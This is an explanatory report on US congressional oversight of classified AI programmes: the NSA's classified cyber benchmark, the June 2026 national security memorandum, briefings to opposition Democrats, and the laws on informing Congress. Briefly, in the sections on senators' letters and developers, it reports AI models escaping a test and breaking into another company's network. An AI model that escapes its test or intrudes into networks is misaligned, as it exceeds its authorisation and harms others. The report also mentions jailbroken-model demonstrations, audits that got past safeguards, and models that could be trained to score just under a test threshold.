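# Which opposition politicians should be briefed on classified AI security and oversight programmes?

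## What is secret about government AI programmes, and who counts as the opposition?

Governments test, use and guard frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models, partly in secret. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and defends military networks, is in charge of a classified test of how well commercial models can break into computers. Other agencies use models from the same companies for military and intelligence work. Politicians in office know about these programmes because they run them, but those outside the governing party know only what someone decides to tell them. They still vote on funding and may inherit the programmes after the next election.

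The question of whom to brief is much older than AI, and most of the rules come from spying and nuclear weapons. It has become more urgent in Washington because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, while President Trump, a Republican, still heads the executive. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees that can ask what the government's secret AI programmes do.

### The vocabulary of secrecy

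A classification level reflects how much harm officials think disclosure could cause. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels for American officials to use: Confidential if releasing the information could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Britain's levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. The 2009 order also barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to save a person or agency from embarrassment. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials follow this rule, because they cannot read the classified documents.

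A security clearance is a formal finding, after vetting, that the state can trust a person with classified information. Vetting officers check matters such as debts, foreign ties and criminal records. Members of Congress do not go through vetting, because their election entitles them to access, but their staff do.

Under a rule called need to know, people with a security clearance may see only the secrets their duties require. In the US, the executive branch judges what those duties require, so an agency can withhold a document even from a senator on the relevant committee.

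A special access programme is a US classified programme with tighter access limits than its classification level alone requires. Its managers typically keep a list of people admitted by name, and a Top Secret clearance is not enough to get on it. The government will not confirm that some of these programmes exist, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell whether any frontier AI work has this status.

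### Four kinds of classified AI work

Classified AI work falls into roughly four kinds: testing commercial models, using AI for military and intelligence purposes, protecting developers against theft and espionage, and responding to incidents. The damage from a leak would differ for each kind.

The testing of commercial models is the best publicly documented of these programmes, and one example is the NSA's classified benchmark of hacking ability. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticises the testing arrangement, but in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) she accepts the reason for classifying the benchmark: an adversary who saw it could work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. A developer who saw it could also train a model to score just under the threshold. The data that testing accumulates is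 a further risk. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gathering model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems makes those systems a target.

Military and intelligence use of AI came into public view through a contract dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of them for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic held out, officials labelled it a supply chain risk and took their business to its competitors. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) records that a federal judge concluded the designation was an unconstitutional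 abuse of executive power. The dispute took place in public and didn't need secrecy, but the missions do, because an enemy who learned which operations rely on which model would know whose data to corrupt and which supplier to attack.

Protecting developers is the least visible of the four. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists possible forms of partnership: sharing threat intelligence, running joint mock attacks on AI systems, helping to vet staff, and improving physical and cyber security at data centres. One named threat is malicious distillation, in which a rival copies much of a model's ability by training its own model on the original's outputs. A leak could expose a company's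 weak points or reveal how an intelligence service found out about an attempted theft, possibly including an informant's name.

The nearest public example of incident response is a June 2026 order from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau used its power over exports to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center reports that the apparent cause was a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws, and describes the stated national security grounds as vague. If such a loophole leaks while it is still open, hackers can exploit it. Most of that harm is gone once the developer has closed the loophole, whereas leaking an informant's name or a benchmark still in use remains harmful.

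The official idea of an incident is also rather narrow. The White House memorandum defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage" in AI systems, whether by accident or through an attack. An AI agent that works properly and breaks into somebody else's network does not fit this definition well. The government also cannot yet count on being told about such events. According to the Hindustan Times, in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter of a new White House task force on AI proposes to examine whether laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards.

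### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns ordinary cyber defence, but section 3 is the secret part. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, where companies and agencies share the software flaws they find and decide which to patch first.

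Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They are the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for network defence. The process must set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no figure and no further definition. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company won't necessarily learn how its model scored.

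The director of the NSA makes the designation, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording is ambiguous, because one sentence refers to both determining the threshold and designating models, and the next gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean either task or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that one official then sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch an error.

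The same three officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the Federal Register text, this period runs before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before a public launch, though press accounts often describe it as a window before publication. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump called off its signing, and the White House adviser David Sacks declared victory when the shorter period appeared, as Breaking Defense reported in *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

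Trusted partners are outside organisations that get a covered model early so that they can repair their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic had already done something similar voluntarily when it showed a preview of Claude Mythos to 150 organisations and people in cyber defence. Under the order, the government and the developer choose the partners together. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for the choice, and Hickok adds that the arrangement gives an intelligence agency a say in who gets privileged access to the world's most capable models.

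Participation is formally voluntary, since the order explicitly imposes no licensing or preclearance requirement and a developer can refuse access. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argued that developers have no such choice about the designation itself: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer, but the agency would presumably need the developer's help to test an unreleased model. It is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the company still disagree. The Brennan Center reads the order as letting the company release the model anyway, though at the risk of official displeasure, which Anthropic's experience had shown could do a company real harm.

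The order contains no provision for reporting to Congress. It requires no notice when the NSA designates a model and no annual count, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body. Any existing statutory duties to inform Congress still apply, since the order requires officials to carry it out consistently with applicable law. But nothing in it ensures that a member of the other party learns there is something to ask about. Some of the secrecy is commercial. Government access comes with nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms that protect the developer, so even a politician entitled to classified information could still be refused on the company's behalf. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework, but the White House has classified the benchmarks and thresholds and has not published the rest, which is unclassified, as Constantin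 (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

### What is public of the June memorandum

Three days after the order, on 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. It replaced a memorandum issued by President Biden, and most of its text is public. Agencies must bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, switch off, degrade or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on. If a company has repeatedly violated the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, but an agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons.

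The White House text has a single sentence on a classified annex, which the public will not see. The annex is due within 90 days, by early September 2026, "to address sensitive national security issues". Testing methods for national security AI are also to be issued "at appropriate classification levels".

Under the memorandum, officials report upwards within the executive branch. Agency heads must report each waiver in writing within 30 days to two White House advisers, one for science and the other for national security. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes in his half of the assessment with Michael Horowitz that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body and that the new approach brings it in-house. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity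 than change in the policy. But he worries that this sort of accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many trust this White House to do so. Like the executive order, the memorandum does not direct anyone to report to Congress.

### How a programme works, and how anyone supervises it

Some secrets concern how a programme operates, such as the test questions, the unpatched flaws, the name of a source, or the mission that depends on a particular model. Others concern how it is supervised, such as who sets the threshold, how many models the NSA has designated, how many waivers agency heads have granted, or whether an official ever overruled a tester. An adversary can use an operating secret directly, but a supervisory secret mostly helps people who want to judge whether the programme is lawful and competent, and the case for keeping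 it from them is much weaker. Nearly all the items that Hickok finds missing from the order are supervisory: an unclassified summary for Congress, a role for the GAO, and some way to tell how the government set the threshold and how consistently it applies it.

The GAO has shown that auditors can publish the results of a security test without revealing the techniques used. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested four widely used AI platforms, got past the safeguards on all of them, and obtained information usable in an attack from each in under 12 hours of testing. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the auditors published the result, the time taken and the limits of the method, but withheld the prompts and techniques that beat the safeguards. These tests were unrelated to the NSA's benchmark, and an audit of public chatbots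 is an easier case than one of an intelligence agency.

In November 2026, the Associated Press, citing former officials, reported that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House could now soften or silence the centre's findings. The disclosure concerned only who supervises the centre and gave foreign hackers no advantage.

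Some information is useful to overseers but risky to disclose. The threshold for a covered frontier model is a test setting that a developer could aim to stay under, but it is also the standard an overseer would use to judge whether the NSA treats companies alike. A list of designated models would help Congress check the agency, but it would also help a spy decide what to steal. A waiver report might reveal that some operation depends on a company the government has publicly excluded. Often a less detailed version, such as the number of waivers without the names, would serve the overseer nearly as well.

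### Who counts as the opposition

Opposition politicians are elected politicians whose party does not control the executive, even if it controls a chamber of the legislature. Their power varies greatly depending on the constitution.

In a system of separated powers such as the American one, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and the president stays in office whoever wins Congress. The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, so a party can be out of the executive and still run the committees that oversee it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate after the November 2026 elections. The president keeps executive action and the veto, according to *2026 Midterm Election* (National Law Review, 2026). The Democrats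 gain the power to hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas.

An opposition politician's position can change quickly. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the GAO's tests as ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of the Joint Economic Committee. In January she is due to chair the Senate committee on homeland security, and according to MeriTalk she has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks. She will belong to the opposition in both posts, but she can set the agenda only as chair. Even then, the executive will initially decide what classified material to show her.

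In Washington, "opposition" and "minority party" can refer to different parties. From January 2027 the minority party in Congress will be the Republicans, who also hold the White House. For the next two years, a rule that officials must brief the minority would require them to brief the president's own party.

A Westminster parliament, such as Britain's, Canada's or Australia's, has no such separation. The government holds office because the lower house supports it, so the opposition can seldom outvote it there, and a party that won control of that house would normally become the government. But the opposition has a recognised head. The leader of the opposition leads the largest party outside government, draws a public salary for the job in Britain, and could be prime minister within weeks. Smaller parties are also in opposition but have no comparable office. Opposition members may chair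 committees here too, but by rule or agreement rather than because they hold a majority. The House of Commons divides the chairs of its select committees among the parties and reserves the one on public spending for the official opposition.

Multi-party parliaments, common in continental Europe, usually produce coalition governments. The parties left out may have no shared positions, and none of their leaders can claim to speak for the others. In countries such as Denmark, where minority governments are common, a party may hold no ministries but keep the cabinet in office with its votes. Such a party is formally in opposition but acts almost as a partner of the government. The German Bundestag traditionally distributes committee chairs roughly in proportion to seats, but in 2025 members rejected every candidate put forward by the far-right Alternative for Germany, then the largest opposition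 party. A government in a multi-party parliament therefore has to choose which opposition parties to brief, and its own security service may be monitoring some of them.

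## What has the opposition in Washington been told about secret AI programmes?

Opposition politicians in Washington have heard about the government's AI work in two kinds of private session, which reporters do not always distinguish. A closed session excludes reporters and the public, but attendees can usually talk about it afterwards. A classified session takes place in a secure room, and attendees may not repeat what they heard. So a senator can use what she learns in a closed session, but not a classified one, to question officials in public.

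### The all-senators briefing of July 2023

The Senate held its first classified briefing on AI on 11 July 2023. Republicans were then the opposition, as Democrats held the White House and a Senate majority. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, organised the briefing with other senators. Elkind (2023) reported in *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* that he invited all 100 senators, so nobody had to decide which Republicans to admit.

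Schumer promised in his invitation that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would explain how the government was using and investing in AI, and what adversaries were doing with it. Reuters' *US senators to get classified White House AI briefing Tuesday* lists four briefers: Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary; Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser; and Trey Whitworth, who ran the agency that analyses satellite images. The briefing was held in a sensitive compartmented information facility, a room at the Capitol built to prevent eavesdropping.

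Later that week, Schumer confirmed in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing* that the session had taken place, and described it as the second of three, after one on the current state of AI and before one on its future. The Senate AI Working Group, the bipartisan group behind the briefings, later wrote as if the classified session had come last, but Schumer spoke within days of it and is more likely to be right. Public accounts contain almost nothing about what the officials said. SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023) describes senators who sounded worried about the future and quotes Schumer as saying that Congress was in "uncharted territory".

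Schumer also ran nine closed but unclassified "AI Insight Forums" in 2023, where technology executives and others spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate has released no comprehensive record of them. They also argue that holding the forums in private contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. That is hard to test, since many bills also fail after open hearings. But their basic complaint is fair, because if the forums covered nothing classified, secrecy law gave no reason to keep the public out.

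The July 2023 briefing is weak evidence of how an administration behaves when its opponents ask about a particular programme it would rather not discuss. Biden's officials were willing to come, the Senate leader who invited them belonged to the president's party, and the subject was broad.

### Company briefings in spring 2026

By the spring of 2026, Trump was president, Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the Democrats had become the opposition. Companies now did much of the briefing because they had built models that could find and exploit software flaws.

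In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, an Axios report, cites a committee aide who said the briefings covered the companies' newest models, the danger to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. Committee aides generally work for either the Republican majority, led by chairman Andrew Garbarino, or the Democratic minority. Axios does not say which party's aides attended, so it is unclear whether any Democratic staff were briefed. OpenAI said the session was one of several it held with House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do.

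A company cannot classify its own secrets, because the 2009 order on classification lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The April sessions presumably included some information of that kind, such as intelligence about the Chinese copying.

Committee members attended a separate demonstration of jailbroken models, whose safeguards have been disabled or bypassed, and talked to reporters straight afterwards. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called the demonstration "very scary" and asked for guardrails. Axios reported that the presenters had shown how such tools might help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing, but it had only a list of topics from the classified sessions.

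On 13 May, Anthropic gave members of the same committee a live demonstration of Mythos, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* names the presenters as Logan Graham, from the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy staff. The session was closed but not classified. Members of both parties attended, but the committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, could not, and neither could the cybersecurity subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, or its top Democrat, Delia Ramirez. Ramirez was to get a summary from her staff.

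The members were as interested in the government as in the model. They asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos, why CISA seemed to lack full access, and whether the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was getting in the way. Committee Democrats then asked the company for a classified briefing. CyberScoop does not give their reasons, but Anthropic's staff could hardly discuss which agencies use Mythos, and on what, in an unclassified meeting.

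GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reports that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, gave a briefing on Mythos to Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Tom Cotton, its Republican chairman. Both men belong to the Gang of Eight, the small group of congressional leaders who hear about the most sensitive intelligence operations. This is the clearest case in the 2026 record of an official responsible for secret AI work briefing the opposition. The public knows of it only because Warner mentioned it to Politico, without giving details, and there may well have been other briefings that nobody mentioned.

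Rudd's briefing also came too early to settle much. Executive Order 14409 did not come until June, so Warner heard about one model before the government had a formal procedure for judging all of them.

### The June restriction and the August letter

Democrats' requests became more pointed after the Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from two of the company's models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so within hours it switched both models off worldwide. Officials and the company then negotiated privately for 18 days. Selected partners got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after its own talks with the administration.

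This chronology comes from a letter sent on 3 August by five Democratic senators: Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but argued that because Congress had lent the executive its power over exports, officials using that power had to keep Congress "fully apprised". They also raised a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network.

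The senators asked nine questions, including what standards officials use to decide that a model is too dangerous to release or export, which laws they rely on, and which agencies decide. They also asked about appeals by companies, whether independent experts might have a role in the benchmarking, and how officials tell a fixable loophole from an ability that nobody should have. All of this concerns supervision rather than operations, except the exact line between tolerable and intolerable abilities.

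They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". They could then quote the unclassified part in a hearing or a campaign, and officials could keep the sensitive details in the annex. This format also makes overclassification easier to spot, since an administration that puts everything in the annex has to defend doing so.

The senators wrote to the secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. It is a little odd that they did not write to the defence secretary or the director of the NSA, who together control the classified benchmark. The most likely explanation is that their immediate complaint was about export controls, which Commerce had used.

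*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, introduces him by his intelligence committee title. His signature matters because few members of the opposition have better access to secrets, yet he still joined colleagues in asking which officials make the decisions. He may not have known, or he may have known more than he could say and wanted the answer in unclassified form. Outsiders cannot tell which, a recurring problem in judging secret briefings from the public record.

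Much of the letter is about commerce. The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, citing a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the June order. One share price is weak evidence, but their claim to information doesn't depend on the commercial argument. Congress would be entitled to ask how officials were using a delegated power even if the restrictions had cost American companies nothing.

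### The unpublished testing framework

A White House official said the voluntary testing framework was ready by the executive order's 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August, the day after the senators wrote, the administration presented the framework to companies in Washington. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present.

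Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in the month to promote it, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that firms that were not at the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute, objected that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

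The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was withholding the document. Forlini suggests possible reasons, including national security and a wish to avoid comments from outside researchers, but could not establish which applied. National security is not a convincing reason for withholding the whole document, because the White House classified only the benchmarks and thresholds and so has not claimed that publishing the rest would do damage. Commercial confidentiality does not explain much either, since rules meant for every developer should not contain any one developer's secrets.

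Companies that the government proposes to test had seen the White House framework for testing AI models, but there was no public sign that the legislators who oversee the government had. In early August, MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* noted that the administration had not said publicly what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

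Four days later Schumer, by then Senate minority leader, asked for another classified briefing for all senators. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a local news report from his home state, he wanted officials to explain how they test frontier models and judge severe risks, how they keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how they plan to defend hospitals, power grids, elections and other services against AI-enabled attacks. His statement gave no date and did not name the officials who would attend. He could only request this briefing, whereas in 2023 he could announce one because a friendly administration had agreed to give it.

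In early October two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials about industry's influence on the framework. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, presented the letter as part of a sustained push for answers. The senators' question follows from the August meeting, because if only companies can comment on a set of rules, the rules may come to suit those companies without anyone else being able to check.

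The five senators' deadline had passed about a month before Gold's report, and Democrats were still pressing for answers. This suggests that any reply they had received was not enough, or at least not in a form they could use. Warner or his colleagues could have received a classified reply without the public learning of it, but that would not have met their main demand for a public process.

### New bodies and new questions in October

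On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead it and that Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would be members. All three serve in the executive branch. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may move more AI policy into classified channels. But Clayton's office already has legal duties towards the intelligence committees, where Democrats have seats, and a White House adviser would not have those duties.

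Later that month Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, requested a closed-door White House briefing by 11 November on the president's own use of AI. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wanted to discuss supplier contracts, security safeguards, any past incidents and how staff keep records of chatbot exchanges. They also asked what stops officials from typing classified information into a commercial chatbot, as The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports.

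Raskin and Garcia had to rely on the press for their examples. They cited reports that an AI-assisted intelligence error had nearly led American forces to intercept a misidentified Chinese ship, and allegations that excessive reliance on AI contributed to a strike on an Iranian school that killed more than 100 children. If those accounts are accurate, they describe the sort of military use that classified programmes conceal, and two senior Democrats either learned about it from the newspapers or had nothing else they could cite in public. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, but did not address the request for a briefing.

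### A partial briefing on an AI-chip case

On 24 November, officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees a classified briefing on a counter-intelligence case connected with Megaspeed. The Singaporean cloud company has reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips, and American authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls meant to keep such chips from China. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) relays accounts of the briefing from the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

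The officials summarised what their agencies had collected. They reportedly left out the most sensitive material, along with a classified memorandum on the case that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had supervised. The staff knew that the memorandum existed and asked for a copy. A partial briefing is much more useful when the briefers say what they are holding back, because the people briefed then don't take it to be complete.

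The committees have staff from both parties, but the reports do not list who attended the classified briefing. The reports rely on anonymous sources, who described the session to two newspapers within a day. Officials who want to withhold the most sensitive items from the next briefing can cite this leak as a reason.

The case also shows that a company can supply some of the information an agency withholds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before three House committees behind closed doors on 1 December and at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Senators could ask him in public about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, even though the agencies would discuss their own findings only in a secure room.

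### Developers as a source for the opposition

In older secret programmes, such as nuclear weapons and satellite surveillance, the state paid for the work and classified it from the start. Contractors often built the systems, but they were bound by the same secrecy as officials. An opposition politician who wanted to know more had to get the information from the government or from someone willing to break the law.

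Frontier AI is different because private companies develop the models with their own money, mostly for sale to the public. They know how they trained a model, how it did in their own tests and when it misbehaved. None of that is classified unless the government gets involved, so the opposition has been able to learn about some of it without any official's permission. Anthropic could demonstrate Mythos to both Democrats and Republicans in May, while it was fighting the Pentagon over its contract. The five senators could write about the July break-in because OpenAI had publicly confirmed it. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents of its own.

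But companies can't say much about the government's side. An outside developer does not know the full benchmark, what the NSA found in a competitor's model, or which missions use its products. It may not even be free to share everything it knows about its own model. If the NSA tests a model and gives the developer a classified score, the company's cleared staff will normally need the agency's permission to disclose it, even to a member of Congress. Nondisclosure terms can also restrict unclassified material. So as more developers join the framework, companies may be able to tell the opposition less about the models that most worry the government.

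No secrecy law prevents a company that has read the unclassified part of the framework from describing it to a senator, and people familiar with the August meeting told Semafor some of what happened there. Handing over the text would still be risky for a company, because the administration decides on its contracts and export permissions and has already blacklisted one developer.

Companies also have their own interests. The members who watched the Mythos demonstration talked about preserving America's lead in computing power and keeping advanced chips from China, both of which matter commercially to Anthropic. The company also gave only its own side of the Pentagon dispute. Such briefings still have some value, and a live demonstration is harder to slant than a set of slides. But a politician who hears only from developers will get a poor idea of where a model fails or whether the government's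 tests are any good, so she needs to hear from the testers too.

### Which posts change hands in January 2027

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reports a gain of 45 House seats, with three races still open in late November. Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become Speaker. CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* reports that Democratic senators chose Schumer on 1 December to lead the new majority.

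When the new Congress meets on 3 January, Democrats will replace Republicans as chairs of every committee in both chambers. Robert Garcia will take over House Oversight, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*, and has already issued 12 notices telling recipients to preserve documents for possible investigations. On the other relevant committees, apart from Hassan's on homeland security, the senior Democrat usually becomes chair. That would give House Homeland Security to Thompson, House Judiciary to Raskin, House Intelligence to Jim Himes of Connecticut and Senate Intelligence to Warner. Garbarino and Cotton will lose their chairs. The majority also hires most of the committee staff, who attend many of the classified sessions.

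Himes's record suggests that these Democrats will not simply try to shut the programmes down. In May he said it would be "insane" for American spy agencies not to have early access to advanced models, according to CyberScoop. The five senators also called for rigorous testing, under a public framework set by statute, but they had no way to make officials explain how the testing works.

New chairs will have more ways to do that. The White House could ignore the October request from Raskin and Garcia with few consequences, but a committee chair can usually issue a subpoena. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that Democrats intend to use that power widely. Subpoenas will probably work best on the companies, which hold many unclassified documents and cannot claim executive privilege, the president's asserted right to keep some deliberations from Congress.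 Schumer will again be able to call the whole Senate to a secure room, as he did in 2023, but this time the officials who know the answers will be working for a president from the other party.

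## What must a US administration tell the other party by law?

No federal statute requires the president to brief the opposition as such. The president and his officials must inform certain committees of Congress and the holders of certain offices, and opposition politicians learn secrets because they sit on those committees or hold those offices. Most of the statutes each cover only one kind of secret activity, so an AI programme's legal category largely determines which Democrats hear about it, and whether they hear before or after it starts.

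### The general duty to the intelligence committees

Section 3091 of title 50 requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of American intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The president must also report illegal intelligence activities promptly. Both parties have members on these committees, so the minority is told along with the majority. Under the same section, an agency does not need the committees' approval before starting an intelligence activity.

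The next section of the U.S. Code, section 3092, puts a similar duty on agency heads for everything except covert action, which has its own rules. They must report significant planned activities and significant failures in writing, with the relevant facts and an explanation of why they matter. They must also hand over material, including the legal basis for an activity, when either committee requests it. A ranking member can ask too, but officials owe the material to the committee, and the majority normally controls its formal requests. Mark Warner would gain that control if he became chair of the Senate committee.

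Officials must fulfil these duties with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". An agency can cite this phrase to delay or shorten a report. But under section 3091, nothing in the chapter allows officials to withhold information from the committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. The most natural reading is that officials may be careful about how they inform the committees, for instance by limiting who is in the room, but may not treat the committees as unauthorised recipients.

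A member who hears something alarming can question officials, object in writing and try to cut off funding, because an agency may not spend money on an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. The committees must also alert their own chamber to matters that need its attention, under its secrecy rules. A member cannot lawfully repeat the secret to reporters or to a colleague who is not allowed to hear it under those rules.

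### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's role. Under section 3093 of the U.S. Code, the president must first sign a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must list every agency that will take a significant part, and no agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

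The president ordinarily reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may tell only the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. Congress created this option in 1980, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

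Each party has four of the eight places, whichever controls Congress. The four Democrats, Schumer, Jeffries, Warner and Himes, will probably stay the same from December to January. But a majority brings one extra right. The president must give a signed copy of the finding to the chair of each intelligence committee, but need not give one to the ranking members. The chairs have been Republicans, so a Democrat could be told about a finding without being entitled to a copy.

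A president who limits notice to the Gang of Eight must give them his reasons in writing. He must also tell the other committee members that a finding exists and describe it in general terms. Within 180 days he must either give the full committees access to the finding or submit a new statement of reasons, and he can renew the restriction this way indefinitely.

The president can also withhold advance notice entirely, but must then "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The section does not define "timely".

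### Special access programmes

The defence secretary reports on the Pentagon's special access programmes to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers and the defence subcommittees of Appropriations. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, requires a yearly report briefly describing each programme and giving its milestones and its past and projected costs. The Pentagon must justify each new programme, and may not start one until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days.

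The secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security, but must then give that information, and the reasons for omitting it, to the chair and ranking member of each defence committee and subcommittee. There are six such panels, so at most six members of the minority party learn the details. Officials call programmes handled this way "waived". As written, the waiver covers only the contents of the reports, not the 30-day notice, but outsiders cannot see how the Pentagon applies it. The U.S. Code has a similar waiver for programmes under alternative compensatory control measures, another set of Pentagon access limits.

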